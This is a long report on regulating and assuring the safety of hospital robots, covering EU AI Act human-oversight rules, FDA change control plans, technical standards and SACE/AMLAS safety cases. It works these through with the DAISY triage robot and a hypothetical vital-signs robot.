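| 20 January 2027 | New Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in medical devices, and equivalent rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

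Aletta may stay exempt from the 2028 rules for longer. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the 2028 date, the European Union lets it keep selling that model under the old rules until the design changes significantly. Aletta has had its CE mark since 2024. Changing only the instructions to reduce supervision might not count as a design change, although it could alter the risk more than a new camera would. The 2030 date limits this exemption for public authorities, but the amendment doesn't say whether a public hospital is one.

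The Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, before they apply. By 2 August 2027, it has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the matching AI Act requirement as well.

A separate reform of the MDR is under way, but none of it is law yet. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would put some software in lower risk classes and replace fixed five-year certificates with continuing reviews, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the MDR and the AI Act, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human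 oversight for high-risk devices.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The MDR has strict requirements for clinical evidence but no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's article on human oversight.

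### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The maker can build the necessary measures into the robot or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to do five things, which would look like this for a blood-drawing robot:

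| The person must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Know that the robot may choose an arm with a dialysis fistula |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep checking tubes after thousands of correct fills |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that "no suitable vein" means none met the robot's criteria |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Send a frightened patient to a phlebotomist |
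| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Press a button that doesn't leave the needle in a moving arm |

A stop button that only cuts the power in the middle of a draw wouldn't meet the last requirement unless the maker also explained what the supervisor must do next.

Article 14 also requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the level of autonomy. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues similarly object to the idea that more autonomy means less oversight.

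But the article sets no response time and no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. The FDA's limit of three Aletta robots per trained supervisor is easier for an inspector to check. The requirement about over-reliance is also hard to enforce, because a paragraph in the manual might formally satisfy it. Hospitals would learn more from the false "all is well" messages suggested in the previous section.

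Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who is allowed to stop the robot but also has six patients to care for arguably lacks that support. The hospital's duties under this article start on the same dates as the maker's. The Act already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July it has stated that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

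The July amendment leaves a gap in the human oversight of supply carriers. The Commission must carry Article 14 over into the Machinery Regulation, but it does not have to do the same with Article 26. The maker of a high-risk carrier will have to make oversight possible, but no equivalent AI rule will require the hospital to give someone time to do it. Employment law may fill part of the gap by protecting staff who work near the machine.

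### Agreeing software changes in advance

Makers of medical devices must normally file a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker agree on changes with the FDA in advance.

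FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 divides a plan for changing AI software into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop and test each change, including the result the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The maker can release a change without a new submission if it follows the plan, but not if it fails the agreed test.

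Such a plan could let a robot move from supervised to less supervised operation only if the device stays within its intended use, which depends on what "less supervised" means.

Suppose Vitestro wanted to lower the share of patients Aletta turns away, which was 6.3% in the Dutch trial. A plan could allow new vein-finding software if Aletta turned away no more than 4% of patients and still succeeded in at least 94% of attempts. At those limits, it would draw blood from about 90% of patients (0.96 × 0.94) instead of 88.5%, leaving slightly less work for phlebotomists. This software change suits a plan well because it is specific and has a measurable result, although testing it would require new needle attempts as well as stored images.

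Letting one supervisor oversee four robots instead of three is harder to fit into a plan. The software might not change, and the evidence would have to show how quickly a supervisor responds when two patients need help at once. Vitestro could specify such a test in advance, but the authorisation limits each supervisor to three robots, so the FDA would probably want a new submission. It would almost certainly want one before patients used the robot with no trained person nearby, because that would change who operates the device and remove the person who has to help after a sudden stop.

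It is therefore easier for a plan to reduce how often a robot needs help than how closely someone must watch it. But supervisors who are rarely called may stop paying attention, so a plan for a supervised robot should test the supervisors as well as the software. For example, it could measure how quickly they respond to simulated faults after several quiet weeks.

Nobody outside the company and the FDA appears to know whether Aletta has such a plan. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the maker specified in the first assessment don't require another one. The European Parliament's health committee also wants to exempt some medical device updates from a full reassessment, according to Calea Europeană.

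Supply carriers and wellness companions need no plan in the US because the FDA doesn't review their software. Diligent can update Moxi's driving, and Expper can let Robin talk without an operator, without asking a device regulator. A hospital that wants control over these changes should have its contract require advance notice of updates and allow it to refuse an update until it has run its own tests.

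### What the technical standards test

Laws usually set general aims, and makers use technical standards to show that they have met those aims. These three matter most for the four robots.

| Standard | Edition | Applies to | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014, with a second edition in final draft in June 2026 | Carrier and companion | Safety of robots that share space with people |
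| IEC 60601-1 | 2005, amended in 2012 and 2020 | Vital-sign companion and blood-drawing robot | Safety and essential performance of medical electrical equipment |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | 2017 | Medical robots with some autonomy | Guidance on describing autonomy and managing its risks |

ISO 13482 covers hazards such as collisions, tipping over, trapped fingers, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot's software. Depending on the hazard, the maker might measure the force of an impact, drive the robot over a slope or inspect the design of the stop circuit. For a carrier robot, these checks are good evidence that it will stop before hitting someone, but they don't show that it can find the right lift.

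The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including machines that carry people. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition covers both personal and commercial service robots, so it should suit hospital carriers better. But ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition, contains no requirements for transporting people. If the final text also omits them, makers of driverless wheelchairs and bed robots will need another standard for passenger safety.

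Neither edition is meant for medical uses. Makers can't use the main standard for factory robots either, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical, healthcare and public service robots. A maker that adds a medical sensor to the companion therefore has to start working with IEC 60601-1.

That standard deals first with hazards such as electric shock, overheating and unstable equipment, both in normal use and after a single fault. It limits the alternating current leaking through most parts that touch a patient to 100 microamperes in normal use and 500 after one fault. The maker must also identify the device's *essential performance*, meaning any clinical function whose failure would create an unacceptable risk, and show that the device maintains it. For a blood-drawing robot, this might include controlling the needle's depth. The tests may provide little evidence about any function the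 maker fails to identify.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and has no pass-or-fail criteria. It uses the four functions introduced in the first section, from generating options to monitoring the result, which a maker can use to show what changes between two versions. For example, if an ultrasound robot's software starts choosing where to scan, selection has shifted from the sonographer to the robot, even though the arm moves as before. The report helps the maker consider what could go wrong after such a change, but it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

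### Two safety cases in England, and the problem of late deliveries

Great Britain has its own medical device regulations but still accepts most CE-marked devices. England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT systems, meaning products that provide electronic information for health or social care. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

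The maker of a companion robot that sends vital signs to the patient record would examine hazards in the product, such as attaching a reading to the wrong child, and give its safety case to the hospital. The hospital would then examine hazards in its own wards, such as nurses making fewer checks because they assume the robot is doing them. Neither could do the other's job well, because the maker doesn't know the ward's staffing and the hospital can't inspect the software.

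This division of work could also help with late deliveries, a hazard that the other rules mostly miss. A robot that delivers urgent blood too late, as nurses at Good Samaritan feared Moxi would, could harm a patient without touching anyone. In the US, the robot isn't a medical device, so its maker has no duty to report such an event to the FDA. Machinery law and ISO 13482 focus on people near the robot, but the patient may be on another floor.

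The AI Act might cover some of these cases. Its amended definition excludes software that only improves efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Paul, Weiss conclude that a product's AI can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever purpose the maker states. A lawyer could argue that a route planner for urgent blood deliveries meets this definition. However, the product must also need an outside assessment, and a carrier with conventional safety sensors usually doesn't.

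An English hospital could choose to treat the fleet software as health IT and record late delivery as a hazard in its DCB0160 hazard log, though it is debatable whether the standard requires this for a robot that moves objects. The entry might specify that the robot carries only samples that can wait an hour, that an alert is sent after ten minutes without progress, and that a named person will fetch the sample.

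## Building the safety case before autonomy reaches patients

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this robot is safe enough to take vital signs in this waiting room", and sets out the reasons and evidence for it. The University of York has published two methods for building one, SACE for a whole autonomous system and AMLAS for any part of it that uses machine learning. York researchers also helped to develop DAISY, a robot that assesses emergency patients. Its first hospital study provides some of the evidence a safety case would need, but leaves out much of the rest.

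### SACE and AMLAS

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the main claim into two parts, that the system is safe within its operating conditions and that it remains safe if it leaves them.

SACE has eight stages. The team describes what the system does by itself and where, then looks for scenarios in which it could cause harm. It writes safety requirements that would prevent the harm, divides them among the system's parts, checks that the design can meet them and looks for new failures the design might introduce. In the last two stages, the team considers what happens when the system is outside its operating conditions and verifies everything by testing or mathematical proof.

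*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to a learned component in six stages. Suppose a robot uses a camera to estimate how fast a patient is breathing. The team first works out how a wrong estimate could contribute to harm. It then sets a measurable requirement, for example that 95% of estimates fall within two breaths a minute of the true rate. It specifies the data, which should include patients in thick coats, and trains the model. People who did not develop the model test it on data not used in training. Finally, the team tests the model again inside the robot.

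Both methods have limits. SACE assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", but defining it is difficult. When the UK Law Commission offered the public three definitions for self-driving cars, none won a majority. SACE also covers only the work done before a system goes into use, so a hospital needs a separate plan for monitoring it afterwards. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so evidence that a model estimates breathing accurately would not show that a nurse responds to the estimates.

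### What DAISY built and tested

University of York's *DAISY* describes a prototype of the same name for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A humanoid robot instructs patients to measure their own blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and to answer questions about their symptoms. Software then applies rules written by clinicians and suggests possible diagnoses, tests and simple treatments, which a clinician confirms or changes.

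AMLAS would not apply to DAISY's rules because they do not use machine learning, but people can inspect them directly. A follow-up PhD project aims to let DAISY consider signs such as a patient's cough and complexion. AMLAS would become relevant if that project used a learned model.

The team first built a copy of a triage room in a laboratory. The University of York reports that even simple devices caused trouble, as hair got in the way of the forehead thermometer and people used the blood-pressure cuff incorrectly. Good test data was also scarce because hospital records often gave the diagnosis reached after further tests instead of the assessment staff could have made at triage.

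A study of DAISY then took place at Scarborough Hospital in northern England, with 156 patients taking part between February 2025 and March 2026. Its entry in the ISRCTN public register of clinical studies, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), shows that the study excluded children, patients with reduced consciousness and anyone who needed urgent resuscitation. An observer stayed in the cubicle. Afterwards, patients returned to their original place in the queue, so the study did not use DAISY's report to decide how long they waited.

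The register entry had no results when the team last edited it, in April 2026. The study's main aim was to find out whether patients accept DAISY, and a secondary aim was to measure agreement with the clinician's opinion. But the primary outcome listed in the entry is whether DAISY produces a report, which measures neither. The study was not designed to show whether DAISY shortens waits or works safely without an observer, and the team does not appear to have published a safety case for it.

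### A safety case for a robot that takes vital signs

The following robot and its numbers are hypothetical. Unlike DAISY, it fits the blood-pressure cuff and finger sensor itself. It then decides whether to alert a nurse or leave the patient in the queue.

**Operating conditions.** The robot may assess conscious, seated adults in one triage room during the day, with a nurse less than a minute away. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a description of operating conditions can be too coarse, for example if it lists "people" when the risk differs between adults and children. The team should specify arm size, because a cuff of the wrong size gives a wrong reading, and exclude arms with a dialysis fistula, which a tight cuff could damage.

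**Hazards.** SACE compares the real situation with what the system has detected, then considers each decision the system could make. For a patient's blood oxygen, the analysis might include these cases:

| Real level | Robot's reading | Robot's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Alert a nurse | Safe if the nurse comes in time |
| Low | Low | Leave the patient in the queue | Treatment comes late |
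| Low | None | Leave the patient in the queue | Treatment comes late |
| Low | Normal | Leave the patient in the queue | Treatment comes late, and the record suggests the patient is well |
| Normal | Low | Alert a nurse | The nurse leaves someone who may need help more |

None of these harms involves a collision or an injury from the robot's arm, and the false normal reading may be the most dangerous.

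Hazard analysis can also begin with the robot's actions. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used two established methods, SHARD and STPA, to analyse a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Analysts use SHARD to examine what would happen if information were missing, late or wrong, and STPA to find unsafe actions that can occur even when every part works. Applied to the vital-signs robot, these methods would identify the risk that a correct alert arrives after the nurse's shift has ended.

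Rules meant to respect patients can also lead to missed examinations. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives sample rules for DAISY. One requires an examination within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids examining patients of a particular religion unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. Both rules could apply to a calm patient of that religion, so the team has to decide which takes priority before the robot encounters such a patient.

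Each hazard needs a requirement, evidence that the robot meets it and an honest statement of the risk that remains.

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cuff stays tight | A mechanical valve releases it after three minutes, even if the software fails | 1,000 bench tests with software and power failures | Bruising in people with fragile skin |
| Low oxygen reads as normal | The robot rejects weak signals, tries once more and then calls a nurse | Comparison with a reference instrument, including patients with low oxygen | Wrong readings that come with a strong signal |
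| A nurse responds late | An alert goes to a second nurse after two minutes | Timed drills on the busiest shifts, including network failures | Both nurses are treating an emergency |
| A patient gets worse after a normal reading | The robot repeats the readings every 30 minutes | Records of patients who got worse while waiting | Sudden changes between readings |

False alarms limit how cautious the robot can be. Suppose it checks 100 patients a day, two of whom have dangerously low oxygen. If it detects 95% of such patients but also raises an alarm for 5% of the others, nurses would get an average of two real alerts and five false ones a day. A robot that raised fewer alarms would distract nurses less but miss more patients with low oxygen.

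The robot also needs a restricted mode for when something fails. If it can't reach the nurses' phones, it could keep taking readings but send every patient to a nurse instead of back to the queue. SACE calls this a reduced capability and gives the example of an insulin pump that stops changing the dose when it loses contact with the patient's records.

Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who make this decision often don't bear the risk themselves. Here, patients bear most of it, so the hospital should tell them what the robot may miss and let them choose a nurse instead.

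### What each kind of evidence can show

A team can collect much of the evidence before the robot affects anyone's care. Each step below exposes patients to more of the robot's decisions than the one before.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds to rare and dangerous situations | That simulated patients and sensors behave like real ones |
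| Bench tests | Whether the sensors are accurate and the cuff releases after a fault | How ill or frightened patients behave |
| Shadow mode | How the software's decisions compare with clinicians' decisions about real patients | What happens when staff act on the software's decisions |
| Supervised use | How the robot works with patients, and what staff have to correct | How safe it would be if nobody corrected it |
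| Limited autonomy | How safe it is for selected patients when help is further away | How safe it is for other patients or in other hospitals |
| Monitoring after release | Rare events and gradual changes | Harm that nobody connects with the robot |

The number of simulated or real patients matters less than their variety. *CUBICS* (2026) cites self-driving car researchers who argue that distance driven is not enough evidence by itself. Developers should also show which scenarios they have covered and how often each occurs.

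A team could also use mathematical proof to check rules such as DAISY's. For example, it could prove that no combination of answers makes the software label a patient "not urgent" when the recorded oxygen level is below 90%. The proof would cover every possible combination, which testing could not. But it would not guard against wrong measurements, such as a recorded level of 96% for a patient whose real level is 85%.

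Shadow mode works better for triage than for surgery or conversation, because reviewers can assess a triage decision on its own. They can compare the software's decision with the clinician's, then follow the patient to find out which was right. Follow-up matters because the two decisions may agree and both be wrong.

The Scarborough study came close to shadow mode, since patients kept their place in the queue. However, they could use DAISY before or after seeing the triage nurse, so if the two assessments disagree, the patient's condition may have changed in between. A cleaner comparison would take both sets of readings within a few minutes and vary which came first.

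Supervised use begins when the robot's output can influence care. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, software for diagnosing eye disease advises clinicians for six months while the clinicians make the decisions. Such a trial can reveal whether clinicians rely too much on the advice, which shadow mode cannot do if they never see it.

### How much a record without serious events proves

Suppose a robot has completed n independent uses without a serious event. If the true chance of an event is p in each use, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

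(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of the 1,633 needle attempts in Aletta's ADOPT trial involved a serious event, the upper bound on the serious event rate is about 0.18%, or one in 545. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 uses without a serious event, which would take 300 days at 100 patients a day. A single event would raise the requirement to about 47,000 uses, because the bound after one event is roughly 4.7 divided by the number of uses.

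The count should include only uses in which the event could have happened. The evidence about missed patients depends on how many seriously ill people the robot assesses, as with aneurysms in ultrasound screening. A study that excludes the sickest patients, as the one at Scarborough did, is safer for its participants but provides less of this evidence.

Missing follow-up also weakens the result. If the team would hear about only half of the serious events, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Harm from delay is especially easy to miss because a patient may collapse hours later on another ward, where nobody knows that a robot took the first readings.

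### Interventions that hide failures

People who supervise a robot prevent some of the harm it would otherwise cause. A clean record under supervision therefore makes the robot look safer than it would be alone. A rough correction is:

harm rate without supervision ≈ observed harm rate + (intervention rate × share of interventions that prevented harm)

Suppose staff supervise 10,000 uses and nobody comes to serious harm. Based on the harm record alone, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.03%. But staff also intervened 40 times, and reviewers conclude that eight of those interventions prevented serious harm and can't decide about two more. If the hospital counts all ten as failures, the estimated rate is 0.1% and the upper bound is about 0.17%, more than five times the bound from the harm record.

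Each time a person intervenes, someone other than the robot's developers should review the case. Reviewers need the sensor data, the robot's next planned action and the person's reason for stepping in. Engineers can sometimes replay the situation in simulation to see what the robot would have done. Unclear cases should count as failures until someone shows otherwise.

The procedure in *Feasibility study to demonstrate patient acceptability and system performance of DAISY* (Waine, 2025) is a good start because it requires the observer to record and explain every interaction with the patient. It also requires the observer to trigger the robot's help function whenever a patient appears to need assistance, but according to the register entry, the observer intervenes only if the patient asks. The first rule would produce more interventions than the second, so a hospital must settle on one rule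 before it compares interventions between two periods.

People may help the robot without appearing to intervene, as when a relative straightens the cuff or a patient sits still because a researcher is watching. The register entry lists a tight cuff as the study's risk and staff releasing the pressure as the safeguard. If the hospital later removes the observer, the robot will need another safeguard, such as the mechanical valve.

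Interventions can cause harm too. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a person who misunderstands what a safe system is doing may override it and make matters worse. Reviewers should record these cases separately because they suggest a problem with training or the display rather than with the robot's decision.

### New hospitals and new software

The 3/n rule applies only if future uses resemble the earlier ones. If one hospital in 20 has a network fault that delays alerts, a test at a single hospital has a 95% chance of missing the problem, even if it covers 30,000 patients. The team would need to test in 59 randomly chosen hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault. Testing the network at each new site would be much cheaper.

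Patients and routines also differ between hospitals. Hawkins and colleagues note that predictions of death among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 depended heavily on each hospital's admission criteria. They also cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. When the vital-signs robot moves to a new hospital, the bench tests of its valve still apply if the hardware is the same, but the evidence about how quickly nurses respond does not carry over.

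A software update can weaken the evidence in the same way. AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the learned component. If a maker updates its robot monthly and each version completes 2,500 uses, no version's own record can bring the upper bound below 0.12%. The maker can argue that older evidence still applies, but it has to show which parts of the robot the update could affect. It can also run the new version on stored readings and investigate every decision that differs from the old version's.

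A system can change even if it doesn't use machine learning. DAISY, for example, lets a healthcare expert add or edit its rules, and each edit creates a version that nobody has tested on patients. A hospital should therefore limit who can edit the rules, and it should rerun a fixed set of test cases after every edit.

### Can safety cases mislead?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms of assurance cases: teams get little guidance on building a good argument, they tend to look for evidence that confirms it, they handle uncertainty poorly, and the method depends on a strong regulatory culture. Safety cases can also create a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking, notes that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

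SACE and AMLAS address the first criticism with standard patterns for the argument. They also mark where the team must justify its confidence, for example by explaining why it believes its list of hazards is complete. These features help, but a team can fill in a pattern without thinking hard, and a neat diagram may make a weak argument look finished.

Supporters reply that paperwork becomes a problem mainly when teams write the safety case at the end. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which applies AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, argues that safety work should shape the design from the start. Much of the evidence then comes from work the team has to do anyway. This is a good reply if the safety case can still change the design, but a much weaker one if the hospital has already signed the contract and announced a launch date.

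*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that methods like AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together. SACE covers some of this, including slow handovers and operators losing skills through lack of practice. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accept that arguments for AI systems have gaps that arguments for conventional systems do not. They propose extensions that they think may partly close these gaps.

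The best protection against confirmation bias is to hire someone outside the project to look for flaws in the safety case. For the vital-signs robot, this person might look for patients whose oxygen is low but from whom the robot picks up a strong, false signal. The team should also write down in advance which results would prove its claim wrong, because it's easy to explain away a bad result after seeing it.

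### When to advance, pause or go back

The hospital could set these example criteria for the vital-signs robot before collecting any data. A robot that can cause more severe harm would need stricter ones.

| Present stage | Advance when | Pause when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The software flags all of 300 patients whom clinicians judged urgent | Any readings are missing from the log | A sensor fails its accuracy check: return to bench tests |
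| Supervised use | 3,000 uses pass without serious harm or an intervention that may have prevented it | A patient suffers serious harm, or nearly does | The software would have missed an urgent patient: return to shadow mode |
| Limited autonomy with a nurse nearby | 30,000 uses in several hospitals meet the same standard, and nurses answer 99% of urgent alerts within two minutes | An urgent alert goes unanswered for five minutes | Staff intervene ten times in 1,000 uses: return to supervised use |

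The first gate gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of urgent patients the robot misses. It will also hold back some good robots, since one that misses only one urgent patient in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. The hospital could allow one miss and test more patients, but it should decide that before the test.

The limit of ten interventions is also a compromise, because a lower limit would detect a rise in the intervention rate sooner but cause more false alarms. If staff normally intervene five times in 1,000 uses, about 3% of blocks of 1,000 would reach ten or more interventions by chance alone. If the true rate doubled, there would be about a 54% chance of reaching the limit in the first block and about a 79% chance of reaching it in at least one of the first two.

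The robot should return to shadow mode after a major software update and start in shadow mode at each new hospital. After a small update, the team could first replay stored readings, then return the robot to supervised use if no decision about an urgent patient gets worse. The team should restart the count of uses towards the next gate unless independent reviewers agree that the earlier evidence still applies.

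Any nurse should be able to pause the robot, but only someone outside the project, such as the hospital's clinical safety officer, should be able to restart it. The hospital also needs enough staff to take vital signs by hand during a pause. Otherwise, pausing the robot would make patients wait longer, and nurses might hesitate to do it.
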